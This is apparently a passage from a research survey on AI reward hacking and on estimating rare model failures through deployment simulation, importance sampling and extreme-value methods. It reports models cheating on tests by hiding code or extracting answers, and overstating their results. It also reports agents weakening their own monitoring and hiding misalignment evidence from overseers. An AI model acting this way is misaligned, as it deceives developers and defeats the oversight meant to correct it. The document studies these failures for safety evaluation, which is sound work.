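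METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate above 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder. An average across both sets would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind the tester included. The true rates may be higher, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

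Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference when METR tested different instructions on one task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of its attempts. It did so in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, and in 70% when told not to reward hack. The figure was also 70% when the prompt said that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. With only 20 attempts per prompt, these differences could be due to chance.

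A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code describing the expected answer. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledged in its system card that the model sometimes cheats.

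The model cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities. METR usually estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded the runs with cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR said this had not changed its conclusions.

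Other rates in Rogero's survey measure different behaviors. The coding company Cursor used an auditor model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark, and it classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. That makes the benchmark a poor measure of skill, but a programmer who finds an existing fix for a real bug has often done a good job. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for cases where models exaggerated their success or weakened a check on their work, and found flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2% of sessions. This rate is much lower than Cursor's, but it is a better guide to harm in use.

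Studies disagree about whether more capable models reward hack more often. Rogero cites two that found they generally do, though OpenAI's models were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. A third study he cites found the opposite. A benchmark by Kunvar Thaman found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions. A low rate of reward hacking on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on the difficult tasks people most want capable models to do.

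In research, the evaluator is often a person who reads a write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

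Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had a known method and a score to compare. A reader with only the write-up would have had to repeat the experiments to find it. The result doesn't show why the models exaggerated. Training may have rewarded confident reports, or the models may have misread their own results. In either case, a developer who trusted the write-ups would have been wrong.

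### Where reward hacking ends and scheming begins

Habit is enough to explain some of these behaviors. Rogero recounts that OpenAI trained a "nerdy" personality with a reward model that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then mentioned them constantly, and there is no reason to think they did so as part of a plan. GPT-4o's flattery could have arisen in the same way. Wen and colleagues' small models may also have learned a style of argument that scored well without representing anything about its readers.

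Williams and colleagues' models are harder to classify. When the researchers let one of them reason in a private scratchpad, it sometimes wrote about manipulating users, nearly always for the users' supposed benefit. This may show intent, or the model may have been justifying a habit after the fact, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer and this model had not used a scratchpad during training. The researchers drew no firm conclusion. Even if the model intended to manipulate people, nothing suggests that it was pursuing more than a good rating in the current conversation.

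There is better evidence that o3 knew its cheating was unwanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan to take the stored answer fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its tricks acceptable. Even when o3 knew a trick was unwanted, it could still have used it out of habit. METR pointed out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so the cheating was evidence of what it had learned in training.

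Changing what a model believes about its grader can help distinguish a habit from the pursuit of reward. In a study Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained o3 on claims about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, o3 strongly favored the grader, and it did so more in later stages of its training. This is evidence that o3 was following the source of the reward, but not that it was scheming in Carlsmith's sense, which would require o3 to seek reward as a means to power later.

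The difference affects how much developers can learn from testing. Testers can find a habit by including the situations that trigger it, provided they recognize the fault. A model that seeks reward may cheat only where it expects the grader to accept the result. It could work honestly on tests that are hard to cheat on and cut corners on work that people check loosely, even if it has no plan beyond the current task.

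Concealment comes closer to scheming. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid its misbehavior, and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. But a model can hide a fault just to get a better score on its current task, as the booking agent did when it hid the error, and as the earlier version of Mythos Preview did when it made its answer less accurate to hide a prohibited method. A model that gave up reward now for an advantage later would be stronger evidence of scheming. For example, it might pass up an easy chance to cheat during testing because a clean record would get it released with fewer restrictions.

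METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would have detected more serious misbehavior. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Some cases remain unexplained, including those OpenAI described in October 2026, in which agents weakened the company's monitoring of them.

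A developer's response to reward hacking could also make scheming more likely. An obvious response is to run a monitor during training and penalize the model whenever the monitor catches it cheating. METR warned that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and cited experiments in which strong training pressure led models to keep cheating and evade the monitor. It suggested using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and fixing those flaws instead of penalizing the model.

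Rogero reports a related result from Anthropic, in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, apparently because the model was then following instructions when it exploited a flaw. But later research found gaps in this method, and Anthropic recommended it only alongside other safeguards. Someone who thinks scheming is unlikely because current models show little sign of it should therefore ask how developers removed the reward hacking they found in those models.

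## Measuring failure rates by sampling realistic use

Even a developer that can tell good answers from bad ones sees only a sample of what the model will do. If the sample contains no failures, the model may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for a sample of that size to show it. A sample without failures is stronger evidence that failures are rare when it includes more tests and those tests closely resemble real use.

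### The rule of three

Suppose the model fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication from a procedure. By this rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 operations without one.

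A million tests without a failure put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. If a service gives a billion responses a day, this still allows about 3,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests, as many responses as the service gives in three days. The developer would have to generate and grade them all before release.

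The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If a million responses contain none of 20 kinds of failure, adding up the 20 bounds gives a total bound of 60 in a million, while counting a failure of any kind as a single event gives a bound of three in a million.

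The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 prompts 100 times each, for a total of a million tests. If failure depends mostly on the prompt, these amount to about 10,000 independent tests, and the bound is closer to three in 10,000.

The bound applies only to the kind of input sampled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an Apollo Research test in which the model worked on a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the model falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. In the baseline version of the task, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is more than ten times that bound.

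### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and had the unreleased model write the next response.

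Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each response for particular kinds of misbehavior. The share it flagged was the forecast for the new model. An automated audit also searched for other kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the results with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with three earlier models. It excluded business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

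The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their method with, and both corrections made the method look worse. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

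### How good the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These prompts covered only nine of the categories. Over three releases, real failure rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

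Thirteen cases is a small sample, and only four came from the GPT-5.4 forecast. The challenging prompts got six cases wrong. In three of those, they produced no extremist content from either model, so there was no prediction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Some forecasts were much further off, and the table shows several of these for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

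| Behavior | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will fail as often as the last one. Overall, the simulation did not beat this assumption. The researchers scored each forecast p against the K cases that the grader found in N real responses, using

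−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It gained a lot on lying about tools and lost about as much on fabricated facts.

Williams and colleagues explained that the assumption that rates won't change is hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation's forecast was closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, and assuming no change can never predict them. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

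The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became about three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Chance can't explain the gap, since 100,000 responses at the true rate should contain about 35 cases. A larger simulation would have given the same wrong forecast with a narrower margin of error.

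The researchers attributed most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. To separate the possible causes, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained. They calculated that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

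The audit for new kinds of misbehavior did better on calculator hacking than the forecast did. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it by running the audit on a simulation of that release. OpenAI could therefore have known about it in advance. This is only one behavior, and a fairly common one, so the result gives little idea of how often the audit would find others.

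OpenAI has used the method for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations matched the real rates to within a median factor of 1.2. This suggests that the environment had become more realistic, at least for disallowed content. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

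### Recognizing a test

Replayed conversations are also harder to recognize as tests. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, including math and coding benchmarks as well as tests for scheming. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

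A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment. They found such signs in 27% of the scheming tests, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Replaying conversations therefore largely removes one difference between testing and use for ordinary chat, which is valuable even if the model has no hidden goals.

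Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent reads and changes files, and an unreleased model working on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some online services. They then asked a judge model to tell a real session from a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the extra information, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

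The simulation was less convincing when OpenAI used it for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The judge picked Astra's simulated sessions as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. On the same 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. That makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it noticed the tests, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

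### Graders and changes in use

Deployment simulation improves the test inputs but not the labels. The researchers checked their forecasts with the same graders they had used to make them, so behavior that a grader consistently missed would not have shown up as a forecasting error. Replaying conversations with the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have produced plenty of flattery, but it would have appeared in the results only if a grader or the audit had checked for it.

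A grader's misses also loosen the bound given by the rule of three. If the grader catches a share s of failures, the upper bound after n clean tests is 3/(sn). A grader that catches half of them doubles the bound, and one that never catches a particular kind of failure gives no bound on that kind. False alarms inflate the measured rate. Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one good response in 10,000. About ten of every 11 flags will be false, and the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 card that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors.

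Some of the graders also rely on the model's reasoning. For example, a claim counts as fabricated if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so Astra's measured rate of such behavior may be lower partly because its reasoning contains less evidence of it.

Use can also change. The replayed conversations come from people using the previous model, and a more capable model may attract different requests. Rates in a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, though OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44,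 compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat is still useful to outside auditors, who can't see OpenAI's private data.

These comparisons all involve chatbots that people used in broadly similar ways. A larger change may produce failures that would not appear in any replay of old conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access until it had added new tests and safeguards.

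### How rare a failure the sample can reveal

Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in GPT-5.4's real traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and the audit found none. To set this threshold, they assumed that the audit would notice any behavior that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of behavior and a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. A behavior expected to occur about 20 times has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or 0.00286%.

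The rule of three would give a bound of about 0.0004% for the same sample, but only if the audit would reliably detect a single case. At a billion responses a day, a behavior just below the researchers' threshold would occur more than 28,000 times daily. For forecasts before release, OpenAI put the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, or about 5,000 a day at the same volume.

The samples are smaller for agents. OpenAI's monitor has a highest severity level for actions that appear to be part of a broader misaligned plan, and it flagged none in Astra's 54,218 simulated tasks. Even if the monitor never misses such an action, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks, using the rule of three at 95% confidence.

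Now consider a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance that a simulation of one million conversations includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%.

A developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. In a service with a billion conversations a day, that failure would happen about 100 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggested sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the bias, but they warned that this could still miss failures that arise only when a new model can do things its predecessors couldn't.

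## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Finding a one-in-ten-million failure through random testing takes tens of millions of tests. Researchers have found ways to estimate such rates from far fewer tests by using more information than whether each response passed or failed. Some measure how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate from that to the failure rate. Others test the cases most likely to fail, then correct for having oversampled them. In the most ambitious work, researchers try to calculate the rate from the network's weights or activations.

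These methods don't all estimate the same probability. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get around their safety training. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. To know how often a model will fail in use, a developer needs to know both how likely each prompt is to produce a failure and how often users send that prompt.

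### Extending the trend

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behavior. A hundred queries might all get acceptable responses in a test even if a few have an elicitation probability of one in 50 and the rest one in a billion. Much of the risk comes from the queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries usually has a higher maximum. Jones and colleagues found that this maximum grows predictably with the number of queries.

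They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

This means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast for the highest probability is 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. A developer could therefore predict failures before seeing any in testing.

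The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, and the line holds for the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues chose this type by analogy with how language models' errors fall during training. The analogy is loose, so the best argument for the method is the accuracy of its forecasts.

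They tested it on Claude models, using queries meant to draw out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save compute, they mostly calculated the probability of a specific sentence or keyword instead of sampling whole responses. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were less accurate. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Forecasts of the share of queries that would exceed a given elicitation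 probability were more accurate, with an average error of a factor of about six, compared with a factor of thousands for the simpler method.

The same scores can be used to forecast the chance of at least one bad response among n queries, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance that at least one query produces a rare harmful behavior can be high even if each query is very unlikely to. If 100,000 queries each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

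The fit uses only ten scores, so it can change a lot from one test set to another. It also assumes that the rarest failures continue the pattern of the less rare ones. Suppose a model is almost perfectly safe but always fails when a prompt contains an unusual string of characters, which appears once in ten million queries. A test set of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not contain the string, so the line through its ten highest scores would not reflect these failures. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for query sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this would require generating that many.

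### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling draws more of the cases that are likely to fail and gives each of them less weight in the result. Let p(x) be how often case x occurs in use and q(x) how often the developer draws it. Let h(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in use is the average of

h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

over cases drawn from q.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is about a certain drug, the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, and it never fails on anything else. The true failure rate is one in a million, so 10,000 random requests would have only about a 1% chance of including a failure. A developer could instead draw 10,000 requests, half of them about the drug. The model would fail on about five of them. Requests about the drug are 500 times as common in this sample as in use, so each failure counts as 1/500, and the estimate is (5/500)/10,000,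 or one in a million.

The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every case that fails. But suppose the model also fails on one in a million of the other requests, so that the true rate is about two in a million. The sample contains 5,000 such requests, and there is a 99.5% chance that none of them fails. The developer will then still get an estimate of about one in a million, half the true rate, with no sign that anything is missing. In the remaining 0.5% of samples, the estimate will be about 100 times too high, which brings the average up to the true rate.

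Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the responses a model might give to one prompt. They drew responses from a less safe version of the model, then weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the less safe version. To make the less safe version, they partly removed a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing requests. If they removed too much, the altered model wrote answers very unlike the original's, and the estimates became unreliable. They therefore blended the two models' word choices and let the original finish each response. Words written after the switch don't affect the weight, because they come from the original model.

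The method gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. With 500 samples, it could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000, even though 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures at that rate. Estimates far below one in 10,000 are harder to trust, since 10,000 ordinary samples were too few to check them.

An estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to other prompts, even ones that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. To estimate the risk in use, the researchers had to combine estimates for many prompts. Estimates for 30% of the reworded requests approximated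 the worst risks among the other 70% well.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also studies responses to a fixed prompt, but without using a less safe model. The method cuts a finished response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule that favors extreme responses then decides whether to keep the new version. The method repeats this with different strengths of bias toward extreme responses and combines the results, reweighting them to recover the original probabilities. The paper's example is a small model trained on children's stories, and the rare event is a story that is very hard to read.

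Other researchers estimate the probability of failure across prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used templates for school math problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in their names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in certain versions. On one template, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b came from problems that used the fraction 2/7. The method first draws versions at random, then repeatedly shifts toward the names and numbers that appear in failures. Finally, it uses importance sampling to estimate the overall failure rate.

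In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for an equally precise estimate, though in another case the reduction was less than fourfold. It also revealed differences that ordinary accuracy scores would hide. On one template, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. However, the method uses failures to adjust its sampling, so if a round produces none, the next round draws from the same distribution. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to find.

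If a failure has degrees of severity, a developer can estimate its probability in steps. Suppose a tenth of prompts produce answers longer than 500 words, a tenth of those produce answers longer than 1,000 words, and so on. After six such steps the probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, although each step involves only a one-in-ten event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They test a batch of prompts and keep the share p₀ with the most severe answers, which sets a severity threshold. They then randomly change those prompts, rejecting any change that brings the severity below the threshold, and repeat with a higher threshold. If this takes k steps and a share s of the last batch reaches the target, the estimate is p₀ᵏ × s.

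The method can work with as few as 200 model runs and doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the researchers could try it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are random numbers converted to text using another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how common the behavior is in use. The method also needs intermediate steps that lead to the failure. Answer length provides them, but a coding agent may delete a database without first doing anything even slightly similar.

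### Estimating from inside the network

Importance sampling and the stepwise method both have to find failures before they can estimate how common failures are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example where the probability of a rare output is easy to estimate without finding an input that produces it. The hash function SHA-256 scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a particular string, but the outputs behave as if they were random, so the chance that a random input produces that string is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

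Wu and Hilton define low probability estimation as the task of estimating the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is a model, x is an input drawn from a distribution D, and C is a yes-or-no test of the output, even if that probability is too small to find by random sampling. They tried this on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of a certain type, such as English words or fragments of code, and the rare event was the model predicting one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. They ran about four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then run the model only 65,536 times.

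Two of their methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the chosen token more likely. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, split each activation just before the model's output into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample and treated them as independent. It could then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, turning n real activations into n² artificial ones, or about four billion from 65,536 inputs. The last method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score.

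Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the normal distribution. Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods based on activations because these methods might offer a new way to make failures rarer. A developer can train a model to reduce an estimate of its failure rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. Training with an estimate based on activations might reduce failures that no search had found.

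The ranking depends partly on how one scores the estimates. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty was

r − ln r − 1.

The loss is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so each method's results were first adjusted with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that a developer would not have the true probabilities needed for this adjustment.

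When they repeated the comparison without it, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety. Quadratic logit decomposition didn't return zero, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in steps, as Eshra and colleagues' does, but changes activations instead of prompts. It was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer a method that overestimates, but it would also make some safe models look unsafe.

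The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since made a more general conjecture. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple case. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate this, but someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million inputs in total.

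The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the same unusual input causes all three, they occur together and the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. Testing each condition separately would give the same results in both cases, so the evidence for independence has to come from how the network works.

ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every type of network there is an estimation procedure, and for every particular network of that type a fairly short explanation of its structure, that together do at least as well as random sampling. If sampling would use 1/ε² runs of the network, the procedure must take about the same time and have an expected squared error no larger than

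ε² × (variance of the network's output).

The procedure also has to be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The explanation could simply contain the answer, so the full version of the principle requires good estimates on average across many randomly chosen contexts.

The explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand, since only the estimation procedure uses it. ARC also conjectures that developers could build it during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. A procedure that only matched random sampling would help little with very rare failures, but ARC expects that one that matched it on every network would do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

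In May 2026, ARC researchers proved a result for the simple case of multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights and random numbers as inputs (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). Their method estimates a network's expected output without running it on any input. It starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description. The description consists of cumulants, which include the average of each activation, how activations vary together, and measures of how far they depart from a normal distribution.

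For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². The researchers proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the required error is small enough and the network's activation functions are polynomials. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

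The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the chance that a unit's value would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. The typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, where that many samples would nearly always give an estimate of zero. The method outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were almost 100 times smaller.

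These results are far from applying to frontier models. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, and training creates patterns that the method doesn't track. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the Alignment Research Center compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction. It expects the next step, handling trained networks, to be much harder, and acknowledges that the method has no practical use until it can handle them. Wu and Hilton's models had been trained, but they had at most four layers, and the event was a single output token. Frontier model developers are more concerned about long responses or sequences of actions, on inputs that nobody can describe with a formula.

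### Detectors and input distributions

Each of these methods needs a way to recognize failures, which ARC calls a catastrophe detector. If the detector is wrong about rare outputs, a better estimation method will not correct the resulting error. As with the graders in OpenAI's simulations, false alarms can far outnumber real failures, and the estimate will leave out any catastrophe the detector misses.

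Most of the experiments avoided this problem by choosing failures that are easy to recognize.

| Work | What the probability is over | What counted as the rare event |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries, and responses to each | Mostly a particular sentence, keyword or multiple-choice answer |
| Angell and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | A response that another model judged harmful, sycophantic or made up |
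| Dorman and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | For example, an extreme readability score |
| Kim and colleagues | Versions of a math problem | A wrong answer to a problem with a known solution |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | A very long or repetitive answer |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Random strings of a given type | One particular next token |
| Wu and colleagues | Random numbers | A value above a threshold |

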